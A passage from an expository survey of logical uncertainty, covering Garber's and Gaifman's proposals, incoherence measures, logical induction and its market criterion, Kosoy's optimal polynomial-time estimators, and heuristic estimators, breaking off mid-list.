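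Pettigrew doesn't need a general boundary, because each person's own history determines which worlds are open to them. Sinan Dogramaci objects that norms of this kind are empty, since for any statement, someone may be unable to rule out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that this shows only that there is no statement everyone must be certain of. Each person has still ruled out some worlds, and must be certain of whatever is true in all the rest. The reply is sound, but the norm then requires very little beyond keeping one's credences consistent with deductions one has already made.

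### Garber's new sentences and Gaifman's small sets

Garber restricts the language instead of starting from the person's history. He says a Bayesian can be seen as building either a scientific robot, with a single language for all of science, or a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. He prefers the second picture. The calculator treats each sentence as atomic, meaning as a single unit whose internal structure it ignores.

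Garber was addressing the problem of old evidence. Let H be Einstein's theory and E the shift in Mercury's orbit. Since P(E) was already 1, P(H | E) = P(H), so E could not raise the probability of H. Clark Glymour had offered this in 1980 as a reason not to be a Bayesian. Garber argues that Einstein gained confidence from discovering that H implies E. Setting P(E | H) to 1 when Einstein made the discovery would not help, because it was already 1. Garber therefore adds "H implies E" to the calculator as a new atomic sentence, which can have any probability, like "it will rain tomorrow".

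One condition connects the new sentences to their parts:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

Anyone who is certain of A and of "A implies B" must therefore be certain of B. Garber proves that credences can satisfy this condition and the probability axioms while leaving almost every such implication uncertain. He also gives a numerical example, in which E is certain and the remaining probabilities are as follows:

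| | "H implies E" is true | "H implies E" is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the scientist learns the logical fact that H implies E, he updates by ordinary conditionalization. He keeps only the first column, and his credence in H rises from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The calculator's user still has to be certain of every truth that depends only on "and", "or", "not" and "if". Garber accepts this and points out that it requires far less than omniscience, since most mathematical truths don't depend on those connectives alone. But Peirce's law depends only on them, so the student with the truth table is still irrational under his theory. The requirement is also impossible for any real reasoner to meet when there are many atomic sentences, because the number of truth assignments doubles with each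 one added.

Another objection is that the new sentence may not mean what its label suggests. Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, notes that "A and B" also satisfies Garber's condition. A stubborn Bayesian could insist that Einstein must have learned something, name it without knowing what it was, and prove the same theorems. To make the sentence mean "implies", van Fraassen considers adding a counterpart of the rule that one proves an implication by assuming A and deriving B. Roughly, if A guarantees B under every credence function a person could reach by updating, she should be certain that A implies B. But E is already certain and stays certain under conditionalization, so she would have to be certain from the start that H implies E, and Einstein would again have nothing to discover.

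Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style* (2017), argues that no Garber-style approach can solve the problem of old evidence and that a more orthodox Bayesian solution is available. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, published versions in which H may explain E without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Even if the critics are right about Einstein, Garber's theorem shows that uncertainty about implications can be consistent with the probability axioms, as long as the axioms aren't applied to the internal structure of the sentences.

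Haim Gaifman's earlier condition on generalizations left no room for uncertainty about arithmetic. In 2004 he instead assigned credences over limited sets of sentences and took account only of the deductions available within them. A person's set might include "the remote digit of pi is even", "the remote digit is odd" and the fact that exactly one of these is true, but not the vast number of intermediate results needed to calculate the digit. A credence of one half in each of the first two sentences is then coherent relative to the set. Two logically equivalent sentences can also have different credences if their equivalence can't be deduced within the set.

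Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, object that a person's reasoning need not match any of these restrictions. For example, someone may know a deep theorem by heart but overlook a consequence that follows in one line. They add that neither Garber nor Gaifman supplies a decision theory for the weaker rules. They also ask what is left of the distinction between coherence and incoherence if, as Hacking proposed, each person determines what counts as possible for her.

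### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent but deny that all incoherence is equally bad. If one person rounds her probabilities to ten decimal places and another rounds to two, both sets may fail to add up exactly, but the second is surely worse. They measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is by dividing the guaranteed loss by the amount at risk.

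Suppose that exactly one of three things will happen and that someone's credences in them are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. She pays a total of $1.50 for three tickets, one on each outcome, and the winning ticket pays $1. She is certain to lose 50 cents of the $1.50 she staked, a rate of one third. If her credences had been 0.34 each, the rate would have been about 2%. A related measure for a single mathematical statement is the gap between the credence and the truth value. A credence of one half that the digit of pi is even has a rate of one half whether the digit is even or odd.

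Incoherent people can still learn by Bayes' theorem. Suppose a statistician knows pi to five decimal places and wants the sixth. She scatters random points over a circle with a square drawn inside it, its corners on the edge. The square covers 2/π of the circle, so the share of points that land in it estimates 2/π. Because 2/π is a constant, she is incoherent if she starts by spreading her credence evenly over all the values from 0 to 1. But Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if she keeps updating by Bayes' theorem, her credences almost surely converge to the true value and her rate of incoherence falls to zero. In their illustration, a sample of 10^16 points makes it more than 99.9% probable that the sixth decimal is 2, which is correct.

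This partly explains why methods designed for coherent reasoners also work for everyone else. But the result requires a steady supply of random data that bears on the unknown constant, and many mathematical questions have no such data. The measure is also a poor guide to choosing a credence. Suppose 0.9 is the sensible credence in the claim that a remote digit of pi is not a 9. Its rate of incoherence is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, so the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Complete certainty has an expected rate of only 0.1, so someone who tried to minimize her expected incoherence would become certain without doing any mathematics.

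### Omniscience as an ideal

Other philosophers would keep the axioms but deny that people deserve serious criticism for falling short of them. Declan Smithies argued in 2015 that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about the empirical world. On his view, everyone has a reason to believe each logical truth, whether or not they have seen a proof, and an ideally rational person believes whatever she has reason to believe. The student with the truth table falls short of this ideal, as everyone does, but a standard can be correct even if nobody meets it.

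Pettigrew agrees with part of this. A being that could reason instantly and without using any resources would have no excuse for not knowing all of logic, whereas it might still have to spend resources to find out how many books are in a library. The remaining disagreement is over what the ideal implies for people whose reasoning takes time and effort, and it seems to imply rather little. No amount of computing time would give a machine coherent credences about arithmetic, so the ideal reasoner is not just a faster version of an ordinary one. Being closer to the ideal is also not always better. Someone who feels sure for no reason that a remote digit of pi is a 9, and happens to be right, is closer to the ideal than someone who sensibly gives it a probability of 0.1.

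### Whether mathematical ignorance shows up in credences

In papers published in the 1990s, Robert Stalnaker questioned the data themselves. People say that they don't know a digit of pi, and they make mistakes in arithmetic, but inferring from this that their credences are below 1 requires a theory. Schwarz develops the point in *Logical omniscience* (2026) with the example of someone walking around in a T-shirt who says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so his ignorance is about how the Fahrenheit scale works. Similarly, a person who says she doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces may just not know what "dodecahedron" means.

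Schwarz thinks the hard cases are different. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. A friend explains that the opponent's bishop can move to a certain square, that the player then has only two replies, and that both lose. The player already knew each of these facts. Schwarz thinks he had all the information but failed to put it together, so his problem is one of access. Schwarz therefore finds impossible worlds unhelpful. If the player gave some credence to an impossible world in which his move was safe, it seems implausible that this was a world where the bishop couldn't move, or one where the bishop's move was no threat.

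David Lewis suggested in 1982 that people keep their information in separate fragments. Schwarz thinks this is closer to the truth but still too simple, because the player can combine two or three facts about the board and fails only when he needs seven or eight.

The chess case is awkward for Pettigrew's claim that a statement can't become true in all of a person's remaining worlds without her realizing it. If every fact the player knows rules out the worlds that conflict with it, the facts together rule out every world in which his move is safe, so he ought to be certain that he is about to lose. To avoid this conclusion, Pettigrew has to keep open a world in which all those facts are true and the move is still safe. He can do so if a world is only a list of truth values, but worlds of that kind do little to explain the player's mistake.

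Schwarz's account fits the remote digit of pi less well. A person who knows a definition of pi has, in a sense, all the information that fixes the digit, but nobody has the computing power to compute it, so it is strange to describe her problem as one of retrieval. Whatever goes on in her mind, she also has to decide how much to pay for a ticket that wins if the digit is even. Fifty cents is a more sensible limit than 99, and a theory of rational belief should be able to explain why, even if the number it uses is not strictly a credence.

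### Permitted credences and good ones

Personal Probabilism does not explain it. A person who has not calculated the digit has not ruled out either answer, so the norm permits any credence from 0 to 1 that the digit is even.

The norm is just as permissive about updating. The woman with credences of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.5 could have arrived at them through different weights: 0.15 on a world where only A is true, 0.15 on one where only B is true, 0.5 on one where only C is true, and 0.2 on one where all three are false. When she notices that C is equivalent to "A or B", only the last world remains possible, and all three credences fall to zero. With the earlier weights, they became 0.19, 0.19 and 0.375. Her original credences don't favor either set of weights, and both updates satisfy the norm. Garber's scientist has the same freedom, since his credence rose to 0.75 only because Garber put 0.3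 in one cell of the table.

Pettigrew leaves aside how reasoning comes to rule out a world, which he treats as a separate problem. Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, argues that an account of which consequences a person can reach has to draw on computational theory as well as epistemology, and outlines a framework that models the resources her inferences use as she works through a task. Even a complete account of those resources would not settle what she should believe about the consequences she has not reached. A mathematician who has not tested a particular number near 10^100 gives it about 1 chance in 230 of being prime. Someone else who has made the same deductions, and so ruled out the same worlds, might put the chance at 90%.

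## The view that it is a problem of learning over time

Suppose the person who gives an untested number near 10^100 a 90% chance of being prime keeps saying the same about other such numbers. After a thousand numbers, she will have expected 900 primes and found about four. Any one of the guesses might have been right, but anyone who looks at her record can see the mistake and make money by betting against her next guess.

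Some researchers think this is what is wrong with her credences. They give up the demand that a reasoner be coherent at every moment, which no program can meet for arithmetic. Instead, they ask that it eventually stop making each mistake that an efficient method could recognize, which a program can do. This demand also explains what is better about the mathematician's 1 in 230, which Personal Probabilism could not do. The two people have made the same deductions, but only the mathematician has learned from past cases.

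### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a minimum standard for any method that assigns credences quickly. The standard uses the sentences "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where ↑ⁿ stands for n arrows. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. Two arrows give 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and probably nobody will ever learn its first digit.

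The sensible credence that a number in the sequence begins with a 1 is still easy to find. Every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and the base-10 logarithm of 3^k is k × 0.4771… The first digit is 1 when the part of the logarithm after the decimal point is less than log10(2), or about 0.301. As k grows, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1. This is a case of Benford's law, under which the digit d comes first with frequency log10(1 + 1/d). The test assumes that the numbers in the sequence follow the same law and that no quick method can predict their first digits any better. A method passes if it answers within a set time limit and its credences approach log10(2) as n grows.

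A programmer could cheat by writing 0.30103 into the code, so the generalized test covers every sequence whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin that comes up "true" with probability p. To look like coin tosses, the sequence must have no subsequence that a quick program can pick out where the frequency of truth strays far from p. The gap allowed over the first m members of the subsequence shrinks roughly as 1/√m, as it would for a real coin.

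The algorithm in the paper passes the generalized test by searching for a suitable class of similar sentences. It checks each possible credence against every proposed class that includes the sentence in question. The check is whether a short program can narrow the class to one in which the sentences already settled are true about that often. The algorithm picks the credence that does best across all these checks. The paper does not establish whether the algorithm's credences converge on sentences with no proof or refutation, or whether any method could pass the test and also be coherent in the limit.

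### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, started from logical relations instead of frequencies. Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement, because a program can meet it while giving arbitrary credences to a claim about a computation until it has run the computation. They therefore added conditions on sequences of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time. The conditions concern the credence in the nth sentence at stage n:

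- the credence in a contradiction approaches 0;
- if each sentence provably implies the next, the credences converge;
- if it is provable at every stage that exactly one of three sentences is true, their credences approach a total of 1.

These conditions require a reasoner to become confident in theorems before it can prove them. If a theorem is grouped with two copies of a contradiction, exactly one of the three sentences is true, so the reasoner's credence in the theorem must approach 1. This holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can list quickly, even if the proofs are far too long to find in time.

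A modified version of Demski's 2012 method meets all three conditions, but its designers had no reason to think it would learn to assign 10% credence to the claim that a given remote digit of pi is a 7. The algorithm for the Benford test could learn such frequencies, but it was not clear how to combine the two.

### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction*, the 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, derives both kinds of learning from a single criterion. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at those prices.

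Time is divided into days. By day n, a deductive process has produced a finite set of proved sentences, and this set never shrinks. The standard example is the set of all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that writes an order for each day. The order consists of formulas for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. These formulas must be continuous, so the order cannot jump when a price passes some threshold. A trader is efficient if it writes the order for day n in time polynomial in n.

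The criterion also uses plausible worlds to value shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world is an assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence released so far true. Like Hacking's personally possible worlds, many plausible worlds are in fact impossible, and proofs rule them out as they arrive.

A trader exploits the market if the set of values

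{value in W of everything the trader holds after day n : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader can gain without limit while risking only a fixed amount. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

Suppose that a sentence and its negation each cost 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so she owes $1 and gains 20 cents. If she repeats the trade daily at these prices, she gains $20 in 100 days without risking a loss or needing to know what the sentence means. If the prices never moved, her gains would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore bring the sum of the two prices toward $1.

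Plausible worlds also let traders profit from sentences that never pay out. Suppose that PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and that a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

This criterion is much weaker than a ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker who has computed one remote digit of pi can still win 50 cents from a logical inductor, because a single win does not count as exploitation. To exploit the market, he would need an efficient method for predicting such digits repeatedly, and if he had one, the prices would be flawed. The drawback is that the criterion allows any finite number of mistakes. If someone set every price to zero on day 23, for example, the market would still be a logical inductor.

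### How the algorithm sets its prices

Prices have to withstand traders who respond to those same prices. For a single trader, the solution uses a rule that adjusts each price by the size of her order. The rule adds the number of shares she would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number she would sell, and keeps the result between $0 and $1. Her orders change continuously with the prices, so the adjusted prices do too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices she places no orders, except perhaps to buy shares that already cost $1 or sell shares that cost nothing, and she cannot profit from either.

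Suppose, for example, that a trader adds the prices of a sentence and its negation, then sells one share of each for every dollar the sum is above $1, or buys one of each for every dollar it is below. At 60 cents each, the sum is $1.20, so she sells a fifth of a share of both, and the adjustment lowers both prices to 40 cents. She then buys a fifth of a share of both, and the prices go back to 60. Fixed points do exist, such as 50 and 50 or 70 and 30, because she doesn't trade when the prices add up to $1. Repeating the adjustment may never reach one, so the algorithm instead searches through possible price lists until it finds one close enough to a fixed point.

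Continuity matters because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader bought such a sentence at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price, the market could not set a price at which she would make no trade.

The algorithm deals with every efficient trader at once by combining them into a pool. It lists every combination of a program and a polynomial time limit, which covers all efficient traders. Some traders lose without limit, and their losses could cancel out the winners' gains if the algorithm simply added up all the orders. It therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that might cost a copy more than its budget in some plausible world. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the pool can never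 lose more than that.

On day n, the algorithm finds prices at which the pool gains at most 1/2^n dollars in any world, so its total gains stay below $1. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of her copies would have a large enough budget to make all her trades. That copy's winnings would grow without limit, and a tiny fraction of them would eventually exceed the $2 that the other copies can lose. The pool would then gain more than $1, which is impossible, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

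### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor has many desirable properties, whether or not it uses their algorithm. Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed.

| Property | What it means | How a trader would profit if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of each sentence approaches a limit. | Buy at the bottom of each swing and sell at the top, holding at most one share. |
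| Coherence in the limit | The limiting prices obey the probability axioms and give every theorem a price of $1. | Buy a cheap theorem every day after its proof appears, or sell one side of a mismatch and buy the other. |
| Provable patterns | If a program can quickly list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth on day n approaches $1. | Buy a cheap theorem from the list, wait for its proof, and repeat. |
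| Calibration | Of the decidable sentences in a quickly listed sequence that cost about 80 cents, about 80% are true, provided that the frequency settles. | Buy or sell whenever the price is near 80 cents. |
| Pseudorandom frequencies | If truth values look like tosses of a coin with probability p, prices approach p. | Buy below p or sell above it, and gain the difference on average. |
| Self-trust | Today's price matches today's expectation of the later price. | Buy before a predictable rise and sell after it. |

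As an example of a provable pattern, suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although PA cannot prove this in general. PA can prove it for any particular input from a record of the run, but the run might take longer than anyone can wait. Since each of these claims is provable and quick to write down, a logical inductor will, from some day on, price each new one near $1, often long before the run could finish. Its prices for the separate claims that the program prints 0, 1 and 2 will also add up to about $1, even if no one can tell which is true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

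When no efficient trader can find a pattern, prices settle at the observed frequency. If remote digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader who kept selling would gain an average of 5 cents a share. So a logical inductor learns both frequencies and the logical relations that inductive coherence requires.

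Calibration needs the proviso in the table because good credences can have a poor track record. Suppose the truth of one sentence depends on the parity of a remote digit of pi, the truth of the next 10 sentences all depends on a second such digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. A credence of one half is right for each sentence. But each new block is much larger than all the earlier ones together, so the share of true sentences keeps swinging between nearly all and nearly none.

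Self-trust also has a conditional form. On the supposition that its credence in a sentence will later be above 95%, a logical inductor's current credence in that sentence is at least about 95%. The theorem is worded to allow for paradoxes, such as a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders buy if the price is clearly below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell if it is clearly above. As the market learns how such sentences work, their prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on.

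Another theorem shows that if PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. If the price fell toward zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12.5, and so on. She would spend at most $1 in total, and there would always be a plausible world in which all her shares paid. The statement that PA is consistent is one such sentence. Given any computable function f, a logical inductor learns to be nearly certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. But it never becomes certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction at all. It therefore fails the Gaifman condition, as must any program whose credences approach a coherent limit.

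### The mathematician who can be trolled

A more orthodox approach is to start with computable credences that respect "and", "or" and "not", and then conditionalize on each theorem when someone proves it. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* and its sequel, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, discuss a serious problem with this approach. Someone who chooses which theorems to prove, and in what order, can push this Bayesian's beliefs up and down as many times as he likes without saying anything false.

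One way to do it uses a self-referring program like the ones that rule out coherent credences. Let X be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, and suppose that the Bayesian gives it a credence of one half and never gives probability 0 to anything PA cannot refute. The troll writes a program E that calculates the Bayesian's credence in "E prints 0" on the supposition that X is false. E prints 0 if this credence is below one half and 1 otherwise. (A close estimate of the credence works almost as well.)

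If E prints 0, the troll can prove that it does, so he can also prove "X or E prints 0". Conditionalizing on this theorem removes every possibility in which X is false and E does not print 0. Those possibilities made up more than half of the probability that X was false, and no possibility in which X is true is removed. If E prints 1, the theorem "X or E does not print 0" has the same effect. In both cases, the odds on X at least double.

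Four such theorems raise the Bayesian's credence from 1/2 to at least 16/17, or about 94%. The troll can then use "not-X" in place of "X". If the odds are 16 to 1, eight more theorems are enough to lower the credence to about 6%, and he can reverse direction again whenever he likes.

A logical inductor is safe from this because its prices must converge whatever order the deductive process proves theorems in. If a troll kept moving the price of X between 6 and 94 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The market does not simply conditionalize on each theorem, so it can learn that such swings reverse.

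The problem does not affect every Bayesian method. *An Untrollable Mathematician* reports that updating on a theorem's provability instead of on the theorem itself doesn't solve it, but Sam Eisenstat found a prior that does. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes this prior as essentially a modification of Demski's and looks for a version that can also handle infinite lists of sentences. *an untrollable mathematician illustrated*, an introduction to Eisenstat's result, calls logical induction "still the gold standard", although logical induction's credences are not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution.

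### How long is eventually?

The theorems about logical inductors describe the long run, which may be very long. The pool gains less than $1 and its other members lose at most $2, so the weighted winnings of any one copy stay below $3. Suppose the trader who sells a sentence and its negation at 60 cents each is number 20 on the list. Her copy with a budget of $1 has a weight of 1/2^21, so the algorithm guarantees only that she will win less than 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about $6.3 million. At 20 cents a day, this elementary mistake in the market's prices could continue for about 31 million days. That figure doubles with each place further down the list, and most traders are far from the top.

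In this example, the number of days the mistake can last has a known limit, because the trader profits immediately. If a trader has to wait for proofs, we can infer little about how long the mistake can last from a limit on her winnings. No program can compute, for every theorem, how long its price will take to come within a given distance of $1 and stay there. If one could, we could use it to decide which sentences are provable in PA, which no program can do. For any sentence, we would search for a proof while checking whether its price met the deadlines the program computed for a theorem. An unprovable sentence has a limiting price below $1, so it would eventually miss a deadline.

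The algorithm is also extremely slow. It tries price lists one after another, and for each it checks every assignment of truth values to the sentences in the pool's orders. Nor can anyone tell it to concentrate on a particular problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. (Work on bounded inductive rationality applies a similar standard to choices, and an agent that acts on a logical inductor's prices faces further difficulties.)

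The choice of traders is another weak point. A logical inductor need not learn a pattern that takes exponential time to find, even though the algorithm runs for longer than any of its traders. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that nothing in the framework depends on polynomial time, which they chose partly for mathematical convenience. Faster traders, such as those limited to linear time, would give a market that needs less computation but learns fewer patterns. This seems a fair defense of the framework, but it means that the criterion does not set a single standard of good reasoning, because what counts as a recognizable mistake depends on how much computation the traders have.

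Garrabrant and colleagues concede the objection about speed and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare their work with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but many practical methods in statistics and machine learning share its basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying something similar in a limited area of mathematics, with a small collection of fast traders and standard approximation methods to find stable prices. In 2016 they said that whether this would work was an empirical question nobody had tested.

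The comparison helps to answer the complaint by Mercier and colleagues that credences which are right only in the limit are useless to finite reasoners. Like inductive coherence, logical induction constrains a reasoner's credences before it has proofs, and those constraints could guide the design of faster methods. But they apply to infinite sequences, and an actual bettor has to price a bet on a single digit of pi today. A logical inductor could price "this digit is a 7" at 90 cents and still satisfy every theorem, as long as it didn't repeat the mistake forever.

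## The view that it is a question of complexity and estimation

Someone who is offered a bet on whether a particular number is prime needs only a good estimate of the probability, not credences in every sentence of arithmetic, and number theory supplies one. Suppose the number is chosen at random from those just below a million. By the prime number theorem, its chance of being prime is about 1/ln(1,000,000), or 0.072. If she sees that it is odd, the chance doubles to 0.145, because half of all numbers are odd and they include every prime above 2. If she adds up the digits and finds that 3 does not divide it, the chance rises to 0.217, because a third of all numbers pass both tests and they include every prime above 3. If none of the 25 primes below 100 divides it, she should be about 60% sure that it is prime. If she tries all 168 primes below 1,000, she will know for certain whether it is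 prime.

Each of these credences is the share of primes among the numbers that have passed the same tests. Some researchers think a solution to logical uncertainty should look like this in general. The impossibility theorems apply to coherent credences about all of arithmetic, but we can still estimate the answer to a hard, finite computation. On this view, we need a theory of which estimates are good for a given amount of computation rather than a new theory of probability over logic, and complexity theory already has most of the tools for this.

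### Estimates that no efficient program can beat

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) develops such a theory, starting from a bet about a license plate. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend who is no better at mental arithmetic than you offers 10 to 1 that it is composite. You can check that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, which puts the chance that it is prime at about 22%. A $1 stake then has an expected profit of 0.22 × 10 − 0.78 × 1 = $1.42, so you accept. It was a good bet, even though you lose because the number is 271 × 28,099.

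The formal version replaces the single number with a supply of questions. For each size k, a probability distribution draws a question x, and f(x) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that reads x and outputs a number in time polynomial in k. In the simplest version, P is optimal if every other polynomial-time program Q satisfies

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

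where E is the average over questions of size k and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other such power. In words, no efficient program has a noticeably smaller average squared error.

Squaring the error rewards honest estimates. Suppose that 21.7% of the questions in a group have the answer yes and that no efficient program can tell which ones. An estimate of 0.217 has an average squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.22 for an estimate of 0 and 0.64 for an estimate of 0.9. If the error were not squared, 0 would be the best estimate. Choosing credences to minimize the expected rate of incoherence had the same problem.

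Kosoy proves that optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. They are calibrated, so among questions with estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, about 70% to 80% have the answer yes, provided that such questions are not too rare. The estimates for two disjoint sets add up to the estimate for their union, and there are counterparts of conditional probability and the product rule for independent events. Some of these results use a slightly different definition, under which no efficient program can find a pattern in the estimator's errors.

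The theory can also explain a credence of one half. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Let g be one that never gives two inputs the same output. Suppose someone chooses a secret string of k bits at random and publishes g of the secret along with a random selection of positions. The question is whether the secret has an odd number of 1s in those positions. The published information determines the answer, so a coherent credence would be 0 or 1. But by a theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, no efficient program can guess the answer noticeably better than chance. The program that always outputs one half is therefore an optimal estimator.

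### What exists, and on what assumptions

That example assumes that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. In general, showing that an estimator is optimal means showing that no efficient estimator beats it, and such results are very hard to prove.

Proving that some optimal estimator exists can be easier. Kosoy proves, without unproved assumptions, that one exists for every problem of this type if estimators may use advice. Advice is a short string that depends on the size of the question and the time allowed, but not on the question itself. The proof takes the best short program for each size and time limit and supplies it as the advice. It gives no way to find that program, and finding it may even be uncomputable. The theorem also uses a looser standard of optimality, which allows larger gaps at some time limits as long as a certain average of the gaps over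 all time limits is small.

A more useful theorem covers problems for which a program can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average. For example, it is hard to tell whether the smaller prime factor of a large number ends in 3, but anyone can make such a question with a known answer by multiplying two random primes. The optimal estimator generates many solved questions, runs every short program on them, and applies the program with the smallest squared error to the real question. The estimator needs advice only if the generator does.

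This method takes polynomial time but is far from practical. If each program may run for up to a million steps, it tests about a million programs on 130,321 solved questions, which could take about 10^17 steps.

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. One example is the question "does program number k halt?", asked for each k. For any k, either a program that always outputs 1 for yes or one that always outputs 0 for no is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do nearly as well as both, so its estimates must be nearly perfect for all large k. Rounding them would then solve the halting problem for all but finitely many k, which no program can do. For a standard hard problem in NP, Kosoy reaches a similar conclusion only by assuming that certain problems in NP have no fast randomized solution.

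### Many questions or one

The same reasoning creates a difficulty for the remote digit of pi. Suppose the only question for each k is whether the digit in decimal place 10^k is even. An estimate of one half has a squared error of 0.25. For every k, either the program that always outputs 1 or the one that always outputs 0 has no error, so one half is not optimal. If the distribution instead draws the decimal place at random from all the k-digit numbers, both programs are wrong about half the time. One half is then optimal, as long as no efficient program can predict remote digits of pi better than chance.

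An estimate is therefore good or bad only relative to a distribution of questions, whereas a credence is supposed to apply to a single sentence. Aaronson's difficulty applies here too, because the digit in place 10^100 belongs to many families of questions and the theory gives no way to choose one. Kosoy proves that under the definition based on patterns in the errors, any two optimal estimators for the same distribution differ very little on average. They can still differ greatly on one question. An estimator that gave 0.9 for this digit and one half for all the others would still be optimal, just as a logical inductor may misprice any single sentence.

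Kosoy chose this restriction. A direct test can settle a bet on 7614829 in a known amount of time. Nobody knows how long it would take to settle whether there is an odd perfect number (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors), and if there is none, no direct check can show that. Kosoy thinks it is much less clear that such sentences have meaningful probabilities. Even the license plate falls outside the theory as it stands, because an optimal estimator could run a polynomial-time test for primes. Kosoy suggests a tighter limit on computation for such cases but does not work it out.

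### Estimates from arguments short of proof

Mathematicians do have opinions about sentences with no time limit. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) examines the usual reason for believing it, which relies on a default rule rather than a proof or a count of examples: if you know the chances of A and of B but nothing about how they are related, you multiply them, and you revise the result if you later notice a connection. The mathematician Terence Tao had described the rule in 2012.

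For a random x near one million, the rule first gives 0.072 × 0.072 as the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime. Each further argument then changes the estimate:

| Argument added | Chance that x and x + 2 are both prime |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0052 |
| If x is odd, so is x + 2. | 0.0105 |
| If x is a large prime, 3 divides x + 2 half the time, instead of a third. | 0.0079 |
| If x is a large prime, 5 divides x + 2 a quarter of the time, instead of a fifth. | 0.0074 |
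| The same holds for every larger prime. | 0.0069 |

The corrected chance is about 32% higher than the initial one. Adding up the corrected chances for all numbers up to a million predicts about 8,250 pairs, and the actual count is 8,169. The expected number of pairs grows without limit, so if different pairs are also independent, there are infinitely many with probability 1.

That probability is not a sensible betting price. The same argument gives probability 1 to the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, until someone notices that one number in each pair is even. Christiano and colleagues say that their probabilities cover only chance, and not the possibility that the arguments so far have missed a connection. A bettor would have to allow for that possibility, and their paper does not specify by how much.

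They propose to formalize this reasoning with a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity X and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of X. The estimator always gives a number and revises it as arguments arrive, whereas a proof checker can't assess a claim until it receives a proof. Suppose one argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 only when ten unbiased and apparently unrelated values are all 1. The estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 should then be 1/1,024. If another argument shows that two of those values are almost always equal, the estimate should rise to about 1/512.

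Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
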